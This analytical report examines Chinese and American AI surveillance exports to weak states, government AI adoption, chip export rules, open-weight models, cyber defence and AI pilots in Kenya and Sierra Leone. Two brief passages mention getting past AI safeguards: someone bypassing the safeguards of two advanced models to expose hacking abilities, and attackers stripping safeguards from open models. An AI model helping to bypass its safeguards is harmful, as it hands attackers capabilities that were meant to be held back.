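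Each camera in the package needs power, repairs and a connection fast enough for video, and the control room needs staff. If a city has 3,000 cameras and one officer can watch 20 screens, it would need 150 officers at a time, or about 750 on the payroll to cover nights, weekends and leave. AI reduces this number by showing officers only the scenes it flags, but they still have to check the flags. Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) cites an independent report that put the error rate of the London police's facial recognition at 81%. Other tests of the technology gave much better results.

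Chinese state banks often lend the money for surveillance systems on easy terms. Semafor gives the example of a $250 million loan from China Eximbank tied to cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision and a control centre built by Huawei or ZTE. Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have got the technology without such loans.

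Tied loans can skew a weak state's capacity towards coercion, because the government can't use a loan for cameras to hire clerks. But some packages also serve other ministries. Kenya's 2019 agreement with Huawei for Konza, a planned technology city, combined surveillance with a national data centre and cloud services for the government.

### Counting the buyers

Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, the best-known count of countries whose governments use AI surveillance, listed 75 of 176 countries in 2019. With volunteers' help, Feldstein searched news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources, and used the least reliable sources only when several agreed. He counted a country if he could document that its government used safe-city platforms, facial recognition or "smart policing", software that analyses data to predict crimes or pick out suspects.

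The index records whether a government has the technology, but not how much it has, whether it works or whether its use is lawful, so a country with one pilot project counts the same as one with cameras throughout its cities. Feldstein deliberately left out intensity scores because there was too little information to assign them fairly.

*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the trade publication IPVM, points out that some of Carnegie's sources described ordinary cameras, including models from 2009 with no AI. It also notes that Hikvision was already selling AI cameras in nearly every country, so the true number of countries using AI surveillance was probably higher than 75. IPVM argues that Huawei ranked first among suppliers largely because it publicised its projects. Feldstein corrected several entries.

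Feldstein's update, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022), raised the count to 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. The data set behind it, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, covers 179 countries and includes "big data" tools as well as AI, so part of the increase may come from the wider definition.

Counts for Africa also depend on definitions. *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (Jili, 2025) counts 16 governments that use Huawei surveillance technology, while CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* lists nine countries with Chinese-backed smart-city surveillance. Spending is more informative but harder to measure. *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (Inter Press Service, 2026) reports an Institute of Development Studies finding that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on surveillance technology.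 The true total is higher, because the researchers found no figures for two of the 11 countries and incomplete ones for the rest.

Nigeria had spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. But Mauritius, one of the best-run states in Africa, has only about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person, against about $2 in Nigeria. Feldstein's 2019 index shows a similar pattern across more countries. It included 51% of advanced democracies but fewer than a quarter of the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, and he attributed the low share there mainly to poor infrastructure. Weak states are still pursuing the technology. In September 2026 Malawi's telecoms regulator proposed AI cameras across the city of Blantyre (Whitehead, 2026, *Malawi's Telecoms Regulator Proposes AI Surveillance Network for Blantyre*).

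### Unrest, purchases and protest

Two studies by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman provide the strongest evidence on why governments buy this technology and what it does for them. *AI-tocracy* (2023) covers China, and *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) covers international sales. Both measure unrest using a database of events in news reports. The table gives effects for a rise of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places or years typically differ.

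| | Within China | International sales |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28,023 police contracts with facial-recognition firms, 2013–2019 | 1,488 export deals, 2008–2021 |
| Comparison | 344 prefectures, quarter by quarter | Autocracies and weak democracies among the 100 largest economies, year by year |
| Effect of more unrest on purchases | Up 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter | Chance of a Chinese deal up 7 to 10 percentage points in the same year |
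| Effect of purchases on protest | Weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect | Not measured |

Testing whether the technology suppresses protest is difficult, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Simply comparing places with more and less AI could therefore make it look as if AI caused unrest. The Chinese study avoids this problem by using weather that makes protest more likely, especially on days when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. It compares how much such weather raised unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI and in those whose police had bought little.

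The weather's effect was about a quarter smaller where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher. It was about half as large where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that prefectures with more police AI were simply better governed.

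The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Police AI was also not randomly assigned, so some other difference between police forces could explain part of the result.

The study also shows that the software needed trained desk officers and photographs of the population. Police forces that bought AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a facial-recognition system that covered at least 30 million people, nearly everyone who lives there. Few fragile states have photographs of nearly all their residents or enough trained desk officers.

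The study of exports found 250 deals by Chinese suppliers, more than by suppliers from any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of high unrest. The increase is large relative to their average of 2.2 Chinese deals each over 14 years, but the simplest version of the estimate is only marginally significant. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States or imports of other advanced technology. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, which suggests that rulers were buying several tools of control at once.

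These results apply less well to the weakest states. The analysis covers only the 100 largest economies because the data include so few deals elsewhere, and this excludes many small fragile states. The international study also uses a broad measure of unrest, which includes news reports of investigations and official disapproval as well as protests and violence.

### Crime in the cities that bought it

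Suppliers sell safe cities as a way to reduce crime. Nairobi is the usual example, because it was Huawei's first safe city in Africa. The system dates from 2014, after the attack on the Westgate shopping centre killed 67 people. Huawei's account, which Feldstein quotes, describes 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic systems and a command centre serving 195 police stations. It credits them with more efficient policing and a significant rise in detention rates, though more detentions do not necessarily mean less crime.

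Huawei also claimed that crime fell by 46% between 2014 and 2015 in the areas the cameras covered. In 2019 Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared this claim with Kenyan police statistics, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi. By 2017 reported crime was higher than before the cameras were installed. A Coda Story writer in Nairobi had never heard of the cameras deterring a robber.

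Hillman and McCalpin found a similar problem in Islamabad, where murders, kidnappings and burglaries rose in 2018 and about half the cameras were reportedly not working. Kampala's system cost $126 million, but no independent evaluation of its effect on crime appears to be public.

The Institute of Development Studies found no compelling evidence of less terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries it studied. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili 2022) reached the same conclusion about crime. The cameras may still have reduced crime, because recorded crime can rise when more victims go to the police, and a citywide total can hide improvements on a few streets. Cities usually install cameras in stages, so a police force could compare streets that have them with similar streets that don't yet. Governments and suppliers have hundreds of millions of dollars at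 stake but have not published such comparisons, which suggests that the results might be unfavorable.

Maintenance is a problem even in fairly capable states. *Vandals target Gauteng's CCTV camera network* (Moyo, 2026) reports that thieves and vandals have disabled several cameras in a R124 million network in South Africa's Gauteng province. In mid-2026, a decade after the first pilot, Cape Town stopped using ShotSpotter, an American system meant to alert police to gunfire within 60 seconds. *Did Cape Town's Gunshot Detection System Work?* (allAfrica, 2026) concludes that the system's results are still disputed. A fast alert helps little if no patrol can reach the street, just as identifying a taxable building raises no revenue if nobody can collect the tax.

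### Why a poor camera network can still help a ruler

The lack of evidence that surveillance technology reduces crime could mean that weak states cannot use what they buy, or that the equipment serves the ruler better than the public. Both can be true of the same network, because following a few known opponents takes much less capacity than reducing street crime.

Suppose half of a city's cameras work, and each working camera recognises 40% of the known faces that pass it. The system then has a 20% chance of recognising a robber who strikes in front of one camera, provided his photograph is on file. Police still have to find him, and a court has to convict him. But an opposition organiser might pass 15 cameras in a week, and the system would have about a 96% chance of recognising her at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁵). The real chance would be lower if she passed the same broken cameras every day,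 but police could still learn a lot about her from a network that does almost nothing about robbery.

Mistakes also matter less to a ruler who does not answer to courts. A false match can ruin a prosecution, but a security service that wants to frighten protesters may not care much if it detains the wrong person. According to ADF's account of the Institute of Development Studies report, none of the 11 countries gives citizens an adequate way to seek redress for surveillance errors.

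Evidence of political use comes from several countries, though most of it is individual reports. Researchers for the institute found cameras in parts of Mozambique where the opposition is concentrated. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, mentions reported use against the opposition in Uganda and activists in Kenya. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia intercept opponents' messages and track their phones. Huawei denied it.

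If the newspaper was right, its report also shows how a weak state can get around its shortage of skills. Huawei offers continuing help to set up and run its systems, so a government can use the company's technicians in place of the ones it lacks. A unit that watches 200 people then needs only a few loyal officers, whereas a tax office that hires foreign technicians still needs thousands of honest collectors.

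### Whether coercive capacity is growing apart

The three kinds of capacity moved together in Hanson and Sigman's data, which end in 2015. Surveillance AI is a good test of whether they still do.

The Chinese evidence shows that police AI can have an effect separate from that of other government AI. But it comes from a state with strong administration, so it doesn't show that a weak state could get the same result. Across countries, imports of Chinese or American AI between 2010 and 2020 were not significantly related to most indicators of state capacity.

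Cameras that help a president watch rivals in the capital increase what Mann calls despotic power, but they will not give the state the infrastructural power to remove an armed group's roadblock 300 kilometres away. On present evidence, the exports have probably strengthened some regimes more than the states they govern.

Imported surveillance technology might also help regimes last. Beraja and colleagues divided autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they had imported during years of high unrest. Only 1 of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter ones. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large in that direction about one time in nine. The quality of elections also declined in the heavier importers. The researchers think a ruler's decision to tighten control may have caused both the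 imports and the decline. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

Helping a regime survive longer may strengthen its governing capacity. In Besley and Persson's model, a ruler who expects to stay in power has more reason to build a tax system, so surveillance could indirectly raise extractive capacity by making rulers feel secure enough to invest in one. It could also make them less dependent on public consent, and so less inclined to offer services in return for taxes. No study yet shows which effect is larger.

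### Demand and supply

In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, a 2020 Brookings Institution paper, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argued that countries buy Chinese surveillance technology partly because conditions at home make it attractive, despite worries about security and privacy. Chinese strategy and the strength of Chinese firms also matter, but she considered it incomplete to describe the trade as China exporting its own form of government, as policymakers in Washington often do. If she is right, blocking one supplier would send many buyers to another.

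Several findings support her. Countries buy more in the year they have unrest, which suggests that they are responding to their own problems. Beraja and colleagues also found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. In Thailand, an interior ministry official told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask". Thai officials also said they deliberately spread their purchases among foreign powers.

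Governments can buy surveillance technology from companies in several countries. Feldstein found technology from American firms in 32 countries and from Japan's NEC in 14. Saudi Arabia had bought facial-recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from the British arms company BAE, while Huawei was helping it to build safe cities. In the 2025 study, American exports were not skewed towards autocracies, but the United States had 215 deals, not far behind China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such sales.

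Supply matters more for poor buyers. Chinese companies supply and finance the vast majority of mass surveillance systems in African cities, according to the Institute of Development Studies, although South Korean, Israeli and American firms also sell there. Demand probably explains when a government wants the cameras, and cheap loans help explain how a poor one can afford them. A Huawei project in Uganda involved both demand and cheap loans. Huawei staff encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers to see its video surveillance system, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Uganda later bought a similar one.

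### Judging a safe-city project

An announcement that a weak state has bought 3,000 cameras is poor evidence of its coercive capacity. An analyst should first ask how many are still sending pictures a year or two after the system opened, and who is paying for repairs. An answer to a parliamentary question or a count by local journalists is better evidence than the supplier's case study.

The location of the cameras may reveal their purpose. Cameras on the streets with the most robberies suggest an effort to reduce crime, while cameras clustered around universities, party offices and protest sites suggest political control. City centres often have both crime and protests, so it is more useful to compare poor districts with high crime to quieter ones where the opposition is strong.

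It also matters who can search the system. Victims of crime have some chance of benefiting if detectives at ordinary police stations can request footage, but very little if only an intelligence unit that reports to the president has access. Court records can help show how the system is used, because footage from a system that solves ordinary crimes should appear in ordinary trials. If the police say that the cameras have led to thousands of arrests but prosecutors hardly ever use the footage, the arrests may have had another purpose.

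## Checking which governments use AI and can keep access to it

Governments buy AI for more than police cameras. To judge whether AI is already widening the gap, an analyst also needs to know which governments use it for ordinary work such as tax and payroll, and how easily a government that relies on a foreign supplier could lose access.

### What governments have bought

The broadest evidence on use is a World Bank count of AI purchases in public contracts. The bank's staff used GPT-5, a model from the American company OpenAI, to search more than 6.1 million contracts, and separated AI for internal (back-office) work from public-facing (frontline) tools.

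| Income group | Countries with internal AI contracts | Internal AI contracts | Average per country | Average per country, public-facing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 338 | 18 | 2 |
| Lower-middle | 48 | 1,302 | 27 | 5 |
| Upper-middle | 43 | 1,190 | 28 | 6 |
| High | 40 | 11,156 | 279 | 42 |

Internal work accounts for 89% of the contracts. Most of what governments bought was predictive AI or software that optimises schedules and allocations, and only 7.6% was generative AI.

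On these figures, the average high-income government has signed about 16 times as many internal AI contracts as the average low-income one. The real gap is almost certainly smaller, because the records are biased towards Europe. One of the main sources is Tenders Electronic Daily, the European Union's tender register, where EU law requires member governments to advertise their larger contracts. Most EU members are high-income countries, while many poorer governments publish few contracts or none. The near-identical averages for the two middle-income groups also suggest a problem with the records, since upper-middle-income governments have better digital systems and ought to be buying more.

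If, for example, the records captured 60% of AI contracts in high-income countries but only 15% in low-income ones, the true averages would be about 465 and 119, and the ratio would fall from 16 to 4. Nobody knows the real shares, but the gap would disappear only if the high-income records were 16 times as complete as the low-income ones.

The count has other limits. Six of the 25 low-income countries don't appear in it, either because they bought nothing or because nobody published their purchases. It also misses free tools and tools that donors run, since these leave no contract. Cameras that a government bought with a foreign loan may be missing too, which would hide some of what weak states spend on AI for policing. The count also gives a small pilot the same weight as a national tax system.

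Data that tax authorities report about themselves avoid some of these problems. By 2023, nearly 30% of tax authorities in low- and lower-middle-income countries said they had a virtual assistant for taxpayers. Some of these assistants may do little more than offer scripted answers, but the figure suggests that poorer governments use AI more than the contracts imply.

### Licences, strategies and obstacles

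An enterprise licence gives an organisation's staff accounts with a generative AI service, usually on terms that protect the organisation's data. The World Bank asked 57 governments about such licences in early 2026. None of the 12 low-income governments had them, while four of the 12 lower-middle-income governments did. Across both groups, only 17% had formal guidelines on how civil servants may use generative AI, though 48% were drafting them. The Bank also found just one national AI strategy among the 25 low-income countries, but this matters less because a strategy is only a plan.

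Twelve governments are a small sample. But governments that answer World Bank surveys are probably better organised than those that don't, so licences are unlikely to be common among the other 13.

Officials around the world most often named poor or missing data as the obstacle to using AI internally. In low- and middle-income countries, the other main obstacles they named were limited budgets and a shortage of skilled people. For public-facing tools, more than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income governments said AI works too poorly in local languages. They also pointed to frontline staff and citizens who lack training or an internet connection.

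These answers mostly describe a lack of complements to AI, such as data and skills. Officials could also choose "limited political interest", but few civil servants have a reason to tell the World Bank that their minister doesn't want to improve the tax office. The survey is therefore good evidence that data and skills are short, but weak evidence that political will is sufficient.

### What citizens use

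Private use of AI has spread much faster than government use, but the poorest countries lag in both. Middle-income countries produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, according to the World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Development* (2025). Low-income countries, where nearly a tenth of the world's people live, produced less than 1%.

Low use could mean that people lack access to AI, or that AI is less useful for jobs such as farming or bricklaying. To separate these explanations, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate how much of each of 18,796 work tasks from an American database of occupations an AI agent could take over. They then weighted the ratings by the mix of jobs in each of 146 countries. AI agents could at least partly take over 22.5% of the work in low-income countries and 48.7% in high-income countries. The difference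 comes from the mix of jobs, because agents can't do the physical work that farming, crafts and manual labour require.

The researchers also compared these shares with how much people in 101 countries use Claude, a chatbot from another American company, Anthropic. People tended to use it more in countries with a larger share of delegable work (a correlation of 0.86). The gap in use between low-income and high-income countries was smaller than expected from their mix of jobs.

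This is mildly encouraging for the lifeline claim, but the evidence is fragile. The study was designed to test whether middle-income countries lag behind (they don't), so the low-income result is a by-product. The usage data come from one company, whose models also rated the tasks. Forty-five of the 146 countries are excluded because they have no usage figure, and the poorest are probably overrepresented among them. Part of the result may also be arithmetic, because use can't fall below zero. Where it is already tiny, it has little room to fall as far behind as the mix of jobs does.

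### Why private and government use diverge

A person needs a phone, a connection and a free account to use a chatbot, but a ministry needs a budget line, a tender, rules on what data staff may enter, and machine-readable records. A country can therefore have many private users while its government has no official access.

National figures also understate how much a government could use AI. Every government employs payroll clerks and accounting assistants, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index ranks these among the occupations with the most work that could be delegated to AI. The World Bank finds that generative AI could help with more tasks in public administration than in the rest of the economy, especially in poorer countries. A low-income country may therefore have little use for AI in farming but a lot in its ministries, which lack licences for it.

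Officials fill some of this gap themselves. In a UNESCO survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received any guidance. Counts of contracts and licences miss this use. It may well help a clerk write a better letter, but it adds little to governing capacity, because the tool can't search government registers, nobody records its advice, and the clerk takes the skill along when changing jobs. It also puts data at risk, since a clerk who pastes a tax file into a free service sends it to a foreign company.

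A government can also use AI to warn a whole river valley of a flood even if few people there have ever used a chatbot. Google offers free AI flood forecasts to 80 countries, many of them developing. A weak state can benefit from such a service, but only for as long as the company chooses to provide it.

### Who controls the supply

Most governments get AI from abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, the most capable at any given time. All 50 of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity. That is about a thirtieth of the world average per person. Only 5% of the region's data centres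 are ready for AI.

Almost no state can build a rival to the leading models. A cluster of 100,000 chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states with little AI capability should aim for something smaller. A government could run existing models for its sensitive work on machines it controls, which would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

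These sums are modest for a middle power but large for a fragile state. Somalia's ID authority could not find $14 million to expand registration in 2026. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that high public debt leaves developing countries little money for costly AI industrial policy, and recommends better governance as a cheaper way to adopt AI.

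A national data centre may not end a government's dependence on other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that stops renting American cloud services and buys American chips instead still depends on the United States.

#### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. Nobody can switch off a copy that a ministry has already downloaded, so these models are the natural fallback for a government that might lose access to a commercial service. They have also become much better. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, narrowed the gap with the best closed models, which customers can use only through their developers' services.

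The largest open models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory and need at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips. A ministry with one server would need a much smaller model, which is often good enough for translating forms or sorting letters. The computing power needed for a given level of performance has also been halving roughly every eight months.

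Access to new open models is less secure than access to copies already downloaded. The strongest open models are Chinese, and China could stop its companies from publishing them. In July 2026 the United States was also reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the models they rely on, along with the machines to run them. Few low-income governments have such machines today.

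#### What the exporters offer

The United States and China both want other countries to adopt their technology. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and federal lenders help finance the sales. China's Digital Silk Road, the technology side of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, has worked largely through loans and contracts for phone networks, data centres and "safe city" surveillance systems.

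Competition between the United States and China could help a weak state get better terms. But buying a complete AI package makes it harder to change suppliers later, and the exporter may attach political conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips, and it could bargain because it had money to invest. Companies that choose their own customers have little reason to sell first to a government that struggles to pay its teachers, so poor states' access will probably depend on how generously lenders subsidise the sales.

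The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals used to make them. The group's founding members included rich countries such as Japan, South Korea and Britain, but no low-income countries. Some fragile states have minerals the group wants. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, mines most of the world's cobalt and could try to trade minerals for access to computing power, although it has a poor record of turning mineral wealth into public services.

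### The American rule on renting chips

Until November 2026, a company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could usually rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, held that providing computing power remotely was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November narrows that exception. BIS (2026) says it aims to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

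The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China, or to their subsidiaries abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, "significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance in total, or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

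The rule is mainly about China, but the arms-embargo list also includes some of the world's weakest states. The State Department's July 2025 update to the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* revised the entries for seven of them: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. All seven were on the World Bank's last combined list of fragile states.

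For these countries, buying chips is harder than renting them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes guidance from June 2026 under which an organisation based in an embargoed country needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it plans to install them. A Congolese state company, for example, could not avoid the requirement by putting its servers in Kenya. Renting is still possible below the threshold, and few fragile governments would need close to 760 H100s. It is unclear whether a ministry counts as a "company" under the new rule.

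Fragile states that are not under an embargo, such as Malawi and Madagascar, face no such barrier. The new rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped how much computing power most countries could import. An analyst can look up any country in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official list of country groups.

The rule's larger effect on weak states may be indirect. If it slows the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models, governments in Africa and Asia that have never rented a chip will have weaker models to fall back on.

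### When the model itself is withdrawn

Export controls can also apply to a finished model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

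Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government order can cut off a service within days, without notice or compensation, even for allies. Other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Fragile states are unlikely to be among the first trusted partners.

The June withdrawal probably did very little harm to low-income governments, since they had so few licences. They will become more exposed to such withdrawals as they adopt more AI. A strong state that loses a model can assign engineers to switch to another. A ministry that bought a finished product from a foreign contractor may have nobody who knows which model the product uses.

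Governments may lose access to AI more often because they can't pay for it than because of American policy. The World Bank warns that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, so prices may rise once those customers depend on them. Governments also have to pay for a subscription every year, and it can lapse if they have no budget for running costs, as repairs to other government systems in fragile states already do.

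### Cyber defence

Unequal access matters most in cyber defence, because how well a defender's tools work depends on what tools the attacker has. A tax office can still answer taxpayers' questions with a two-year-old model, but a two-year-old tool guarding the office's database may fail against an attacker who has a current one.

Attacks used to be limited by the number of skilled people who could carry them out, and AI is loosening that limit. Research on cyber security describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which are underfunded, run old systems and can't make use of AI defences against better-equipped attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski extend the idea to whole countries. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open models or get commercial accounts under false pretences. Restricting access to AI by nationality may therefore stop law-abiding ministries more reliably than criminal gangs.

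Weak states also have more to lose from cyberattacks as they digitise. In 2022 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment, led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Costa Rica is far better governed than most fragile states. A country that has moved its payroll and ID records into central systems is a bigger target than one with paper ledgers, and people can't replace leaked fingerprints. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, a summary of a Foreign Affairs article, argues more broadly that cybercrime and other disruptions from AI will reach countries that share few of its gains.

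There are two reasons not to overstate the problem. Most successful intrusions still rely on basic failures such as unpatched software and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski find that AI doesn't yet let attackers into systems without these failures. And much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and checking code, doesn't need a frontier model.

Countries without strong defensive AI can also benefit from it. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it, and a government in Chad gains as much from the fix as one in France if it installs the update. In many fragile states nobody has a full list of the government's computers, so a small team that keeps such a list, installs updates and makes backups would probably add more security than a licence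 for the best AI model.

### Signs that access is changing

| Sign | Access is widening if | Access is narrowing if |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise licences in low-income governments | Ministries pay for them from the national budget | Licences lapse when a donor's grant ends |
| Open-weight models | New ones keep closing the gap with the best closed models | Developers stop publishing them, or the gap grows |
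| Export licences for fragile states under embargo | BIS regularly approves chips for hospitals or tax offices | Applications stall for months |
| Models that developers withhold from the public | Trusted partners include poor countries' cyber-security teams | Only rich allies qualify |
| Price of a fixed task, such as translating a thousand forms | It keeps falling | It rises as companies stop selling below cost |

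Announcements of new data centres or export deals belong lower on the list because they may never lead to a working service. The first row is the most informative about weak states, because a ministry that renews a licence with its own money has found a use for it, while one that lets it lapse either could not pay or did not need it.

A supplier's decision to stop serving a country is the hardest change to see. A company may judge that sales in South Sudan are not worth the legal risk, even if the law allows them, and no regulator will announce that decision. An analyst can look for such decisions by comparing AI companies' published lists of supported countries from year to year, and by asking someone in the country to try to open a paid account.

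## Testing whether weak states can catch up

The best argument that weak states can catch up is that AI could let them skip part of the decades it takes to train enough auditors, radiologists and statisticians for a modern government. In Bangladesh, software that checks for diabetic eye disease let clinics screen 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30% more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their eye photographs than when they had to wait for a human grader.

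A weak state also has fewer old systems to replace. A ministry that still uses paper can start with current tools, while a rich country's pension office may depend on decades-old software that staff are afraid to switch off. Poor countries that do have software often use the same programs. Of Africa's 54 countries, 53 use the program DHIS2 for health data, so if one of them builds a tool on it, the others could adapt that tool.

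AI can now help to supply some of the records, staff and software that supporters of the divergence claim say it needs and these states lack. Researchers have used it to digitise large tables at about a fiftieth of the usual cost. At that rate, a land registry could digitise its ledgers for $100,000 instead of paying $5 million to have them typed up. AI agents can also write and maintain software, which matters to a ministry that can't keep a programmer on a government salary.

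IGC's *From promise to practice* describes a small test in Zambia, where statistics staff use 300-page manuals to turn survey answers into job and industry codes. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, classified industries and broad occupations better than human coders and could save about 130 workdays a year.

That is roughly half a year of one clerk's time, so it won't transform a statistics office. A digitised land ledger will also miss any owners who never registered, and somebody still has to record every later sale. The IGC expects AI to make capable systems faster but not to fix broken ones. A few trials inside weaker administrations now exist, and they are a better guide than either side's reasoning.

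### Court mediators in Kenya

Since 2016, Kenya's courts have sent many civil disputes to a mediator before a judge hears them. Court officers used to choose the mediators themselves, often by phone and with a spreadsheet, and finding one could take ten days. The pool has more than 2,000 people, each accredited only for certain courts and types of case. Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues (2026) report in *SMaRT* that the officers' choices were barely better than assigning mediators in turn.

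Their algorithm estimates how much each mediator raises the chance of a settlement, adjusting for the court, the type of case and the period. A mediator one standard deviation better than average raises it by about 11 percentage points. When a case arrives, the algorithm also simulates the cases likely to come next, so it may hold back a strong mediator whom another court will soon need. It discourages giving anyone more than three cases at once. The officer sees a suggested name and can refuse it.

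In simulations with real court records, the algorithm usually led to more settlements than simpler rules did. The courts have begun using an algorithm of this kind, and its developers now expect it to raise settlement rates by up to 8%. An earlier estimate was 10 to 20%.

One finished experiment gives reason for caution. Researchers randomly assigned court cases to mediators with above-average or below-average records, according to the public registration for *Mediator Value Added and the Matching of Mediators to Court Cases*. The project team reported in the World Bank's *A Justice System's Leap from Records to Results* that both groups settled about the same share of cases, although the better-rated mediators closed theirs 15% faster. The algorithm depends on past settlements predicting future ones, and there was little sign of that in this experiment. Some ratings were based on as few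 as four cases, which may be part of the reason.

The clearest gains came before any algorithm chose a mediator, when the World Bank team and Kenya's courts replaced scattered paper and spreadsheets with a single case system. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of cases with faulty data fell from 73% to 2%, and delays in appointing and paying mediators shrank by about 60%. A strong state would already have had such a system, so Kenya caught up on this step, mostly with ordinary software.

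### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but clinics receive them only once a quarter. The national supply agency estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled, while other clinics had more than they could use. An American-funded project began building supply-chain software in 2018, and five years later it had reached about 8% of health facilities.

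Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, used a cheaper method that needed no new equipment in the clinics. Their model forecasts how much of each product a clinic will need, using the monthly reports that clinics already send through DHIS2. Each clinic had at most 37 months of data per product, and the poorest clinics had the worst records, so the model is trained on data from all clinics together. Where a clinic's own reports are sparse, it relies on an estimate of the local population from census and satellite data. A second program then divides the national stock to minimize unmet demand.

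In May 2023 the government used the tool in 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen by a randomised schedule. The researchers compared 312 clinics there with 746 elsewhere, weighting the comparison clinics so that their earlier trends matched. Patients in the five districts received 19% more of the medicines that the tool allocated. Other analyses gave gains of 15% to 27%. The government began using the tool nationwide the next quarter. The server costs $30 a month.

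This is the best evidence so far for the lifeline claim. The government now owns the tool, and it works with poor data. But the study randomised only five districts, so a local event in one of them could have moved the result. Comparing neighbouring clinics on either side of a district border did give a similar gain of 21%. The randomised comparison covers a single quarter, and the data end in November 2023. The study measured medicines handed out, so it is unknown whether fewer mothers died.

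The number of clinics that ran out of a product did not fall significantly. Chung and colleagues reply that reducing that number would be a poor target, since an agency could meet it by leaving a few busy hospitals without stock.

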